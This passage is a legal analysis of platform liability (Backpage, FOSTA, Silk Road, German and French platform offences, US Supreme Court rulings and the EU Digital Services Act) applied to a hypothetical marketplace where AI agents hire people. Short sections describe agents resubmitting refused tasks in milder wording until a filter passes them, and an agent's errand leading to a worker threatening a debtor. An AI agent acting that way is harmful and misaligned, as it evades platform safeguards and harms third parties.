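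## Backpage: a platform prosecuted for its users' advertisements

Section 230 does not protect against federal prosecution. The owners of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, won most of their civil cases but still went to prison. A newspaper group launched the site in 2004 to compete with Craigslist. At first it charged only for advertisements in its adult section, most of which offered escorts, and that section came to earn nearly all its revenue. Prosecutors argued that the escort advertisements were really for prostitution, which is illegal almost everywhere in the United States. Much of their evidence was about how Backpage moderated these advertisements.

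### The civil cases

*Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2025), which the free-speech group and four allies filed in support of Backpage's owners, lists the site's court victories. Federal courts blocked laws in Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey against publishing sex advertisements that involved minors. The Seventh Circuit stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to stop serving the site. In California, two judges in turn dismissed pimping charges.

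Backpage's most important victory was Doe v. Backpage. Three young women whom traffickers had advertised on the site while they were minors argued that Backpage had designed it to suit traffickers. The site did not verify phone numbers, accepted anonymous payments, and removed data that could have shown the time and location of photographs. In 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that these were choices about how to publish other people's content, so Section 230 barred the claim. The judges suggested looking to Congress for a remedy.

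FIRE's list omits a 2015 ruling against Backpage, in which the Washington Supreme Court let three other girls sue because they alleged that the site had written its posting rules to help pimps avoid police attention. If that was true, Backpage had helped develop the unlawful content and was not just its publisher.

### Words removed before publication

A US Senate subcommittee published evidence for that allegation in January 2017. It found that from 2010 Backpage had used a filter called "Strip Term From Ad", which deleted words such as "teenage", "young" and "amber alert" (an American police notice about an abducted child) and allowed the rest of the advertisement to run. By late 2010, the company estimated that it was editing 70% to 80% of its adult advertisements. A user who entered an age below 18 got an error message and could then enter a higher age. Backpage closed the adult section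 within hours of the report's release, but similar advertisements soon appeared in its dating section.

In *United States v. Lacey* (2024), Judge Diane Humetewa of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona summarised the evidence from the criminal trial in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as the law required at that stage. Much of it came from Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, who had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the government. Ferrer testified that the moderators' main priority was to coach prostitution advertisers and keep them on the site. Staff deleted terms like "incall", which means that the customer goes to the prostitute, but left the advertisements up.

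Other evidence was unrelated to moderation. Early on, staff copied escort advertisements from Craigslist to attract the people who had posted them. For years Backpage paid $4,000 a month to a website where men reviewed prostitutes, and the two sites linked to each other. When outside groups objected, Backpage removed the links but let advertisers keep their review numbers, so customers could still look up the reviews. Advertisers who posted in bulk had direct access to managers. The owners' presentation for potential buyers of the company said Backpage's other classified sections gave "plausible deniability".

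In 2018 a district judge in Massachusetts heard a new version of the Doe case. One of the women now alleged that Backpage had rewritten her advertisement to make her look like an adult, and the judge let that claim go ahead under the existing law.

### The charges, and knowledge of particular advertisements

A federal grand jury indicted the owners in March 2018, and the government seized the website in April. Ferrer pleaded guilty that month to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. The sales director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty in August to conspiring to facilitate prostitution.

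The main charge was under the Travel Act, a 1961 statute aimed at organised crime. It punishes anyone who uses the mail, the internet or another interstate facility intending to promote or facilitate certain unlawful activities, and then acts to further them. The indictment had 50 Travel Act counts, each based on one advertisement. For each count, prosecutors had to prove that the advertisement was for prostitution and that the defendant had the specific intent to help, which required more than knowing that the site attracted prostitutes.

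The two sides disagreed about whom the defendant had to intend to help. The defence wanted the jury to look for a link to "the particular business enterprise" behind each advertisement. Humetewa told jurors that the defendant must have associated himself "in some significant manner" with the purpose of promoting "any business enterprise involving prostitution offenses". According to FIRE, a prosecutor then told the jury that the government didn't have to prove knowledge of the particular advertisements. *CW prepares to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025), a note by the defendant Scott Spear's lawyers at Cohen Williams, maintains that Spear had never seen the advertisements or known they existed.

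The jury convicted Spear over 17 of the advertisements. The evidence of a link was strong for eight of them, because the same woman had posted them all. Ferrer had corresponded with her, believed she was a prostitute, given her a discount code and restored her editing rights. Spear was liable for Ferrer's conduct under the Pinkerton rule, which holds a conspirator responsible for foreseeable crimes that others commit to further the conspiracy.

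The evidence for the other nine was weaker. For most, it was largely a photograph that moderators had deleted before letting the rest of the ad run. In one, the advertiser had spelled out a phone number in words, which Ferrer said was a trick banned users used. Humetewa held that Spear's work on the moderation rules was enough.

FIRE argues that the Constitution requires knowledge of the specific unlawful speech. It also cites two Supreme Court decisions on aiding and abetting. In 2023 the Court ruled that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used its service, and in 2025 it rejected a similar claim by Mexico against American gun manufacturers. These rulings would protect a site that knew only of misuse in general, but they are less helpful to one that gave prostitution advertisers special treatment. Under these rulings, the nine other advertisements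 are the weakest part of the case.

### Verdicts, acquittals and sentences

The first trial, in September 2021, lasted less than two weeks. The judge at the time, Susan Brnovich, declared a mistrial because prosecutors and their witnesses kept mentioning child sex trafficking, a crime nobody was charged with. The Ninth Circuit refused to block a second trial, as Law Street Media's *New Trial to Proceed in Criminal Case Against Backpage.com Operators* reported. James Larkin, a co-founder, killed himself shortly before the second trial began in August 2023.

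The table covers the defendants' cases from the jury's verdict in November 2023 to their sentences in August 2024. Its sources are Humetewa's order, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced* and, for the fine, ABC News' *Backpage.com founder Michael Lacey sentenced to 5 years in prison*.

| Defendant | Jury's verdict | Counts on which the judge acquitted | Convictions left | Sentence |
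|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lacey, co-founder | Guilty on 1 count, not guilty on 1, undecided on 84 | 50 of the undecided counts | 1, for money laundering | 5 years and a $3 million fine |
| Scott Spear, executive vice president | Guilty on 39 counts | 10 | 29, including 17 under the Travel Act | 10 years |
| John Brunst, chief financial officer | Guilty on 32 counts | 15 | 17, for conspiracy and money laundering | 10 years |
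| Andrew Padilla and Joye Vaught, operations managers | Not guilty on all counts | None | None | None |

Humetewa first acquitted Lacey on 53 counts and corrected this to 50 a few days later, according to *Backpage* (Brown, 2024), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The original order had struck out three counts that Humetewa's reasoning supported. Because of the same error, Brown gives 18 acquittals for Brunst instead of 15. Lacey still faced 34 undecided counts when Humetewa sentenced him. All three men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which received briefs in 2025.

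Most of the money laundering acquittals were on charges of spending criminal proceeds. To prove that offence in the Ninth Circuit, prosecutors must trace more than $10,000 to a crime or show that the whole business was criminal. Adult escort advertisements brought in up to 96% of Backpage's revenue at times, but Humetewa ruled that this did not make every dollar criminal. The charge is therefore a remote threat to a small marketplace. If a platform kept an assumed $2 from each $10 task, it would need 5,000 unlawful hires to earn $10,000. RentAHuman had completed only about 5,500 jobs of any kind by March 2026.

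Concealing proceeds is a separate offence, with no minimum sum and no need to trace the money to a particular advertisement. Banks and card companies had been dropping Backpage since about 2012, so its executives routed payments through companies with bland names. The site also turned to cryptocurrency, which some users bought through Paxful, an online bitcoin marketplace. Brown argues that officials pushed the banks to leave and then prosecuted the company for finding other ways to take payments. Backpage may have needed new banks for that reason, but that doesn't explain why it had to hide from them what it sold.

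### FOSTA and its effects

Congress had meanwhile acted on the First Circuit's suggestion by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018, a few days after Backpage was seized, so the government had closed the site without the new law.

FOSTA made it a crime to own, manage or operate a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the offence involves five or more people or reckless disregard for sex trafficking. The act also removed Section 230's protection against some state prosecutions and some lawsuits by trafficking victims. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the government's argument that "promote or facilitate" means aiding and abetting. On that reading, the new offence covers much the same conduct as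 the Travel Act but carries a longer maximum sentence.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence in nearly three years, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide. They had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms between 2014 and 2020, mostly under older laws. Officials explained that the offence was new and the older charges worked. Only one person had sought damages under the section that created the offence, and a court had dismissed the claim.

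Websites reacted much faster. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate's vote, before the bill became law, and Reddit banned several forums about paid sex. Neither waited for a court to decide what "facilitate" meant. Craigslist's personal advertisements were free, so keeping them was hardly worth the risk of prosecution.

Many sex workers had used these sites to find clients and check them before meeting. In 2020 Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' collective, published an online survey of 98 sex workers. About 72% reported less economic stability since FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. People who had suffered were probably more likely to answer, and it is hard to separate the effect of the act from that of losing Backpage in the same week. But the reports are plausible, because someone who loses a way to screen clients may have to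 accept riskier ones.

Supporters of the act reply that these losses must be weighed against the harm to trafficking victims, including children, whom pimps had advertised to a national audience. They note that online sex advertising fell sharply in April 2018. Much of it returned within months, but it was spread across more sites, which may have made it harder for traffickers to reach so many buyers in one place. This spread also made investigation harder. The Government Accountability Office found that sites had moved abroad, and cited an FBI document in which the bureau reported that losing Backpage had significantly reduced its ability to find victims and traffickers. Neither side has a reliable count of trafficking before and after the act.

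### When moderation becomes evidence

Brown's main objection is that websites get in trouble whether they allow explicit offers or ban them, because prosecutors treat a ban as proof that the site knew about such offers. She regards Backpage's editing as the trial and error that every site with user content went through in those years.

That would be a good defence of a company that refused the advertisements, because refusing one costs the company money and prevents the sale, so it is poor evidence of an intent to help. Backpage often deleted the incriminating words instead, published the advertisement, and kept the advertiser and the fee. Doing this can be very good evidence of an intent to help, particularly if the company also pays for links from a site that reviews prostitutes.

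The objection is stronger against the nine weaker counts. Many honest websites delete a nude photograph and leave the text, and the deletion alone does not distinguish them from Backpage. They would have to rely on a jury to see that they had no wider plan.

Staying out of moderation did not reliably protect Backpage's executives. Spear, who approved the moderation rules, was convicted over 17 advertisements. Humetewa found that Lacey knew what the site had become and profited enormously, but that there was too little evidence of his own intent, partly because he had no role in moderation. Lacey still faced 17 Travel Act counts under the Pinkerton rule, and when he was sentenced for money laundering, Humetewa told him "You didn't do a thing," holding his inaction against him. Padilla and Vaught had managed moderation from day to day, yet the jury acquitted them of everything.

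### Automated screening of agents' listings

Backpage's word filter was automatic, but this protected nobody, because people had chosen the words to remove and decided to run the rest of the advertisement. A marketplace that told an AI model to make listings "compliant" would face the same risk of prosecution if the model removed the signs of a crime from a listing and the task was still published. Even if the managers had read none of the listings, a prosecutor could look for their intent in the instructions they gave the model and in what they did after learning how it behaved.

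A filter that only refuses listings is much safer for the platform, though it leaves records. Suppose a model gives a listing an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and the platform refuses only those above 90%. The listing runs, and the score stays in a log. The log alone would be weak evidence against the platform, since every filter needs a threshold and a lower one would block more lawful work. Messages showing that managers had raised the threshold because refusals were costing them fees would be far worse. Safety consultants advised Backpage to screen advertisements bought with prepaid cards, a possible sign of trafficking, but executives rejected the idea because up to 70% of transactions used such cards.

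Repeated attempts are a bigger problem when the customer is an AI agent. A person who saw Backpage's error message had to think of a better answer, but an agent can submit dozens of versions of a task in a few minutes until one passes. The platform then has a record of refusing a job and accepting the same job in milder words. A platform that never looks for such sequences has probably been careless, but if employees see them and let the account continue because it pays well, their conduct is much closer to what Ferrer described. The same record would also let the platform stop the account after the second or third attempt, so deleting it to avoid creating evidence would benefit only a platform that wanted the business.

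### The three test examples

The Travel Act covers a fixed list of activities, including prostitution, drug dealing, extortion and arson. Fraud is not one of them, so prosecutors who pursued a platform over the account-farming listing would have to charge it with aiding a fraud or conspiring to commit one. Leaving the listing up, even after complaints, would probably not be enough unless they could show that the platform meant the fraud to succeed. The risk would rise steeply if a filter deleted "shared password" from the listing and published the rest, or if an employee gave the poster a discount for ordering accounts in bulk.

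A platform has the strongest reason to avoid comparing listings when the surveillance of one person is split into separate errands. If its software links three errands to the same person and an employee ignores the warning, a prosecutor can prove knowledge that the platform would not have had without the comparison. Even then, ignoring a warning is normally careless, and liability for helping a stalker requires intent. A privacy filter that deletes people's names from listings is a harder case, because it might remove the only detail that would have alerted the workers, much as Backpage's filter removed words that would have alerted the police. An honest reason for the filter would still be a good defence.

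Agent overreach could fall under the Travel Act, because threatening a debtor for money can be extortion, and a single act of extortion is enough. The operator's innocence wouldn't necessarily protect the platform, since the worker who makes the threat commits a crime that others can aid. If the platform's filter missed the listing, nobody at the platform intended to help with the threat. If a moderator read "scare him into paying", changed it to "visit him about the debt" and told the worker separately what the job involved, the evidence against that moderator would be stronger than the evidence on most of the nine advertisements.

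## Silk Road and Telegram: when running a marketplace is itself a crime

The main charges against Backpage's owners each concerned a particular advertisement. Prosecutors took a broader approach to Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road from early 2011 until October 2013. They treated the marketplace as a criminal agreement between him and its users. Germany and France have since made it an offence to run certain kinds of platform, so their prosecutors don't need to prove an agreement.

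### How Silk Road worked

People could reach Silk Road only through Tor, software that hides a user's internet address, and could pay only in bitcoin. When a buyer paid for drugs a dealer had listed, the site held the bitcoin in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery, then paid the dealer, minus a commission. Buyers rated the dealers. By the time police closed the site, thousands of dealers had sold about $183 million worth of drugs on it.

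Escrow and ratings matter more in an illegal trade than in a legal one. An eBay customer who receives an empty box can complain to a card company or go to court, but someone who orders heroin from an anonymous stranger can't. Silk Road's escrow and ratings gave buyers and sellers a reason to trust each other without the law's help.

Ulbricht also moderated the site, and his rules banned sellers from offering stolen credit cards and contract killings, among other things. This didn't help him in court, because he had clearly allowed heroin sales on purpose.

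### An agreement with strangers, made by software

A criminal conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people to commit a crime. Ulbricht argued that he had only provided a website, as eBay does, and had never dealt directly with most of its users. In *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*, Judge Forrest (2014) refused to dismiss the charges. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so she decided only whether they described a crime.

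Forrest borrowed the idea of offer and acceptance from contract law. When Ulbricht launched a site designed for drug dealing, he made a standing offer to anyone willing to pay his commission and follow his rules. A dealer who signed up, even months later, could be accepting that offer.

Software handled each sale, but Forrest wrote that "whether an agreement occurs electronically or otherwise is of no particular legal relevance", because people design the automation and choose to use it. She gave the example of an automated telephone line that invites callers to press 1 to join a drug-trafficking group. Pressing 1 would be strong evidence of agreement even though nobody answers the phone. Paying commission and putting bitcoin in escrow could also be evidence of an agreement.

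An operator who sends an AI agent to such a site to buy drugs is in much the same position as the caller. If the agent goes there unprompted, the operator has agreed to nothing. The agent can't conspire either, because American federal law requires a real agreement between two people. But the owner of a hiring marketplace could conspire with a worker who knows that a job is criminal, even if the agent's operator never intended a crime.

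Ulbricht differed from eBay's managers in his intent. Forrest accepted that people who run a marketplace for lawful trade are unlikely to be conspirators when some users break the law. Ulbricht had compared himself to a landlord whose tenants deal drugs, but Forrest thought he was more like a builder who designs a house with secret exits and hiding places for drugs and money.

*‘Silk Road’ Ruling Will Hurt Online Commerce* (2014), published on Eric Goldman's blog, called the decision troubling for other marketplaces. The requirement to prove intent protects an honest business at trial, but it offers less protection before then, because a judge has to accept the prosecution's account of why somebody built the site.

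In February 2015 a jury convicted Ulbricht on all seven counts, including drug trafficking and conspiracies to launder money and sell false identity documents. Judge Forrest sentenced him to life in prison that May. She considered evidence that he had tried to pay for five murders, though none seems to have happened and no jury convicted him of ordering one.

The Second Circuit upheld Ulbricht's conviction and sentence in *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017). According to JD Supra's summary, the appeal was about searches, testimony and the length of the sentence, so it did not test Forrest's theory of agreement. President Trump pardoned Ulbricht on 21 January 2025. The pardon freed him but did not overturn Forrest's ruling, which other judges can follow but don't have to.

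### Germany's offence of running a criminal marketplace

Germany created its offence, section 127 of the Criminal Code, because of automation. The bill that introduced it, the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2021), explains that a person who helps with a crime must know at least its main features. But someone who runs a fully automated marketplace may not know what a given user is selling, and may not care as long as the commission comes in.

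Zöller (2021), in *Criminal liability for the operation of criminal trading platforms on the internet*, argues that existing law had no gap to fill and that the drafting is badly flawed. An earlier case supports his first point. In 2018 a court in Karlsruhe sentenced the operator of a darknet forum to six years in prison for aiding illegal arms sales and negligently causing the deaths of nine people in Munich, who were killed by a gunman who had bought his pistol on the forum. But the forum had a section for weapons, so the operator knew more about its trade than the owner of a fully automated site might.

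Under section 127, prosecutors must prove that the platform's purpose is to enable or promote crimes on a list, but not that the owner knew of any one sale. The list includes all serious offences and many lesser ones, such as fraud, forgery and drug dealing. The section covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to a site for hiring people, or even to a chat group that somebody administers as a market.

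The German federal government lists several signs of a criminal purpose, including ready-made categories for illegal goods, mostly criminal offers, and a location on the darknet. A few lawful listings on a criminal site, or unlawful ones on an honest site, don't change its purpose. Owners of lawful platforms have no duty under this section to check listings unless something points to an illegal offer. Eisele, a law professor, told parliament that it was right to exclude platforms that users merely exploit in individual cases.

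The required state of mind is less demanding than in Ulbricht's case. The owner need only think that the platform may have a criminal purpose and accept this. Most businesses would also face the higher of the usual penalties, six months to ten years, which applies when somebody runs the platform commercially.

### France's offence, and the case against Pavel Durov

France added article 323-3-2 to its Penal Code in January 2023. It punishes the provider of an online platform who knowingly allows people to transfer products, content or services that are manifestly unlawful. The offence also requires that the platform either admits only people who use anonymising technology, as Silk Road did, or breaks its legal duties, which include keeping data that can identify the people who post.

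| | Germany, section 127 | France, article 323-3-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of platform | One whose purpose is to enable or promote listed crimes | One that requires anonymising technology or breaks duties such as keeping identification data |
| State of mind | Accepting that the platform may have a criminal purpose | Knowing that it allows manifestly unlawful transfers |
| Basic maximum | Five years in prison, or a fine | Five years and €150,000, as enacted |
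| Higher maximum | Ten years, for instance for running the platform commercially | Ten years and €500,000 for an organised group, as enacted |

A mostly lawful platform is therefore at greater risk in France than in Germany. The German offence depends on the platform as a whole. The French offence, as worded, could apply to a site with thousands of honest listings if its owner knowingly allowed some unlawful ones and kept no proper records. Poor record-keeping alone doesn't prove the offence, because the owner must also know about the unlawful transfers.

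The French article also makes it a separate offence to provide escrow or brokerage for transactions on online platforms if the sole or main aim is to carry out, hide or facilitate unlawful transactions. This offence would not normally cover an escrow business that serves all kinds of customers.

Pavel Durov is the best-known person to face a charge based on the article. He founded Telegram, the messaging service through which the Leyton arsonists' organiser got his orders. It had nearly a billion users when French police arrested Durov near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, judges placed him under formal investigation, which in France means they see serious or consistent evidence but have not decided whether he should stand trial.

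One charge is complicity in running a platform that enables illegal transactions by an organised group. Others concern drug dealing, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, and refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested. The Paris prosecutor complained that Telegram had answered almost no judicial requests. Telegram doesn't require anonymising software, so the platform charge presumably depends on the company's other duties, such as keeping records.

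Durov replied that it was wrong to charge a chief executive with crimes other people had committed on his platform, and that only 0.001% of users were involved in crime. That would still be nearly 10,000 people. His figure would be a good defence against the German charge, but not against the French one, which depends on what he knew and how the platform met its duties. In September 2024 Telegram changed its policy and said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests.

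The judges released Durov on €5 million bail and barred him from leaving France. They let him travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted the travel ban in November 2025. The investigation was still open then, and no court had ruled on whether the offence covers a general messaging service.

### The American limit for general-purpose services

The US Supreme Court has made it hard to hold a general-purpose business liable for its customers' crimes. Its three unanimous judgments, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, involved quite different industries.

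In Twitter v. Taamneh, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the attack because they knew the group was recruiting on their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, including in how their software recommended its posts, and the family had not linked the companies' help to the nightclub attack.

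In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, Mexico argued that American gun companies had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who armed drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a helper must want the crime to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had assisted, and the companies had not given those dealers special treatment. They could have supervised the dealers more closely, but the law on aiding a crime did not require them to.

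Cox v. Sony is the most detailed evidence of what a service can know without becoming liable. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of suspected music piracy in 2013 and 2014. In that time, Cox disconnected only 32 customers for repeated piracy, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

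The Supreme Court reversed that verdict in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable*, 2026). A provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no other substantial use.

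Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a video recorder, but an internet provider deals with its customers continuously and can stop serving one once it learns what that customer is doing. This objection is even stronger for a hiring marketplace, which handles money for every new task.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting as well. She thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because it could not tell who was using a connection. Even after three notices about one house, the infringer might be anyone in the family or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A marketplace would struggle to use this argument. RentAHuman may not know the operator's name, but it knows which account posted a task, what the task says and who took the job.

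Thomas's stricter rule would help the marketplace more, but it applies to copyright. For most other wrongs, a victim would have to meet the test in Taamneh and overcome Section 230.

### Taking part in a crime, and failing to stop it

The three Supreme Court defendants could all have done more to prevent crime, but none gave criminals any help that it did not also give other customers. By contrast, Ulbricht built his whole service around the needs of drug dealers, and Backpage's managers gave known prostitution advertisers discounts and editing rights.

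The help itself can be ordinary. In Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 case on which the Court relied in Taamneh, a woman kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business and handled the sale of the stolen goods. He shot and killed a homeowner during a break-in. She didn't know about that burglary in advance, but the court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly served the business for years. Bookkeeping and escrow are normally harmless, but either can amount to participation when someone knowingly provides it to a criminal business over a long period.

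Repeated dealings with one customer can also make a seller's knowledge evidence of intent. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a conspiracy conviction against a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company had encouraged the large orders with bulk discounts. A marketplace's bulk discount for an account farmer would be similar evidence.

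Failing to act can still support other evidence. In Grokster, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Court noted that the companies had not tried to develop filters. That alone would not have been enough, but the companies had also courted former users of Napster, a service that closed after a copyright case, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software.

### Where an agent-hiring marketplace stands

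RentAHuman is much closer to eBay than to Silk Road. Anyone can open its website in an ordinary browser, most listings are lawful, and most are priced in dollars or euros. In February 2026, 12% to 17% of listings were abusive, though not all of those were crimes. That share is too large to call isolated, but it is far from the mostly criminal range of offers that would suggest a criminal purpose under German law.

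The site is also more closely connected to its users' acts than Twitter or Cox was. Cox earned the same monthly fee whatever its customers did online, but RentAHuman takes a cut of each job, so it earns money from an unlawful job only if that job goes ahead. The table lists design choices that would make such a marketplace more like Silk Road.

| Feature | Compatible with an ordinary marketplace | Closer to Silk Road |
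|---|---|---|
| Registration | Agents can sign up quickly | The owner requires Tor, or deletes records so that police can't identify posters |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency is one option | Users must pay in cryptocurrency, and the site mixes payments to hide their source |
| Escrow | One set of rules for all tasks | Special rules for unlawful jobs, such as a refund if an email provider closes a false account |
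| Categories | Errands, deliveries, research | "Verified accounts" or "people tracking" |
| Fees | The same percentage for every task | A higher percentage for tasks that other sites refuse |
| Ratings | Punctuality and quality | Praise for workers who ask no questions |
| Complaints | Staff are slow to answer | Staff warn the poster or help open a new account |

One of these facts alone would rarely be enough. Forrest pointed out that anonymity is not itself a crime, and a company might delete records to protect its users' privacy. The special escrow rules would be more damaging than most, because somebody would have had to anticipate how a fraud could go wrong and write a rule for it.

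A marketplace for agents also advertises through its tool descriptions, which eBay and Silk Road did not need. An agent connected through MCP reads a short description of each tool to decide when to use it. A description such as "hires people for tasks other services reject" might attract unlawful work even if no human customer read it. A court could still treat it as encouragement, because somebody at the company chose the words and knew that agents would read them. If the company's own model had written the description, a prosecutor would need evidence that staff had asked for such wording or had kept it after seeing its effect.

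### Accounts, errands and the frightened debtor

Merely leaving the account-farming listing up would probably not be a crime in Germany or the United States. Fraud and forging data are among the offences in Germany's section 127, but one listing, or even several, doesn't give the whole site a criminal purpose. The risk is higher in France, where a prosecutor could argue that both parts of the offence were present if staff knew the accounts were meant for fraud and the platform also broke its duty to keep identification data. A category for bulk accounts, with its own refund rules, would be dangerous in all three countries.

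Surveillance split into separate errands is hard to fit into any of these offences. The French article requires something manifestly unlawful, and no single errand meets that test. The German list includes murder but not ordinary stalking, so the purpose of the surveillance could matter. This would change if the owner sold a feature that divided tasks so workers could not guess their purpose, and promoted it to people who wanted to follow someone. That would resemble Forrest's house with secret exits, although the owner could point out that companies also divide up work to protect trade secrets.

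In the agent overreach case, the operator has not agreed to a threat, so any conspiracy would have to be between the worker and somebody at the platform. Unlike Silk Road's standing offer, an offer to arrange errands does not invite crime, and a worker who accepts the job has not agreed with the platform to frighten anyone. The German offence probably wouldn't apply either, because threatening someone into paying a genuine debt is usually coercion, which is not on the list.

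The platform's staff might learn of the threat only afterwards, for instance if the agent disputes the quality of the work and an administrator reads the worker's report. Releasing the escrowed payment would not make the administrator an accomplice to that threat, because nobody can help with a crime that is already over. If the same account then posts the same job about another debtor and the administrator approves it, the payment for the first threat becomes evidence that the administrator meant to help with the second.

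## Russmedia and the European rules for online marketplaces

A marketplace that avoids the German and French offences can still owe damages or fines in Europe. Section 230 protects an American platform even after a victim complains, but the European Union's exemption ends if a platform learns of an unlawful listing and leaves it up. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a marketplace must also check some advertisements before publishing them.

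### An exemption with conditions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation from 2022, covers online intermediaries that offer services in the EU, wherever they are based. RentAHuman has carried listings in Barcelona and Porto, so it would be hard to argue that it serves only Americans.

Article 6 shields a host, meaning a business that stores information at a user's request, from liability for that information. The host loses this protection if it knows of illegal content and doesn't quickly remove it or block access. When a victim claims damages, it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, point out that the exemption creates no liability of its own. If the exemption doesn't apply, the claimant must still identify a national or EU rule that the host broke.

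Under Article 8, EU countries may not make a host monitor everything its users post or search for illegal activity. Article 7 lets a host search voluntarily and in good faith without losing the exemption for that reason alone, which avoids the problem that the Stratton Oakmont ruling caused in the United States.

A host must also give people an electronic way to report illegal content. Under Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a report gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". Under Article 18, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. This duty applies whether or not the host wanted the crime to happen, and even if the crime is already over.

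Small firms are exempt from some of the other duties. The EU counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| DSA article | Effect | Does it apply to a company of three? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Exempts a host that doesn't know of illegal content or removes it quickly | Yes |
| 8 | Rules out a general duty to monitor | Yes |
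| 16 | Requires a system for reporting illegal content | Yes |
| 18 | Requires hosts to report suspected threats to life or safety | Yes |
| 30 | Requires some marketplaces to identify business sellers | No |
| 34 and 35 | Require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks | No, unless it has 45 million monthly users in the EU |

### Too active to be a host

The exemption is for neutral intermediaries, and a marketplace can lose it by becoming too involved in its users' business. L'Oréal v eBay concerned eBay users who sold counterfeits and free samples of the company's cosmetics. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2011 that eBay could store offers, set the terms of its service and charge for it while remaining neutral, but would lose the exemption for particular offers if it helped to optimise their presentation or promoted them. In 2024, Judge Merchant in New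 York treated eBay's help with drafting as neutral, so the same feature could remove a marketplace's protection in the EU but not in the United States.

Even a neutral marketplace loses the exemption if it ignores facts from which a diligent business would have realised that an offer was unlawful. This standard is close to constructive knowledge, but the marketplace must have been aware of the underlying facts. It can learn of them from a complaint or its own investigation.

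Two later cases concerned whether a business was an online intermediary at all. A Barcelona taxi association sued Uber, which argued that it only connected drivers with passengers. In 2017 the CJEU held that Uber was supplying transport because it had a decisive influence over the service. Uber set the maximum fare, collected the money, had some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct, and used amateur drivers who would not have offered rides without the app. In 2019 the court held that Airbnb Ireland was an online intermediary, because hosts set their own prices and hosts and guests had plenty of other ways to find each other. Airbnb's payment system, ratings and insurance didn't change the result.

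RentAHuman is much closer to Airbnb than to Uber. The hirer sets the task and the pay, and the operator or the operator's own agent picks the worker. The platform would become more like Uber if its own model set the price, assigned the worker, assessed the result and removed workers who refused too many jobs. It would then be selling errands, and Article 6 would not protect it in that role.

### Article 30 and the missing hirer

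Article 30 requires marketplaces to identify sellers, not the anonymous customers who may pose the danger. A marketplace where consumers can buy from traders must obtain each trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, identity document and payment account details, as well as any trade register number. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), it must then make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products and services.

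A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, and a consumer is a private person acting outside their business. On a hiring marketplace, the worker sells a service and the hirer buys it. The table applies these definitions to the four possible pairings of worker and hirer.

| Hirer | Worker | Whom Article 30 identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Professional, such as a self-employed courier | The worker |
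| Private person | Someone doing an occasional errand | Nobody |
| Business | Professional | Nobody |
| Business | Someone doing an occasional errand | Nobody |

The article therefore covers such a marketplace only in part, and the person who wants the task done does not bring the marketplace under it. A private operator who hires a courier to follow somebody counts as the consumer whom the rule protects. RentAHuman's referral listings for cryptocurrency exchanges may be an exception. If the poster was acting as a business, the listing arguably promoted a service to consumers, and the poster would be a trader.

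RentAHuman probably doesn't have to identify anyone under Article 30 yet, because small firms are exempt. A larger rival would have to check the identity of its professional workers, but could let the agents that hire them sign up with just a name and an email address. A legislature could fix this by extending the duty to whoever posts a task.

### The advertisement on Publi24

The CJEU has used data protection law to require marketplaces to identify who posts some listings. On 1 August 2018, someone placed an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

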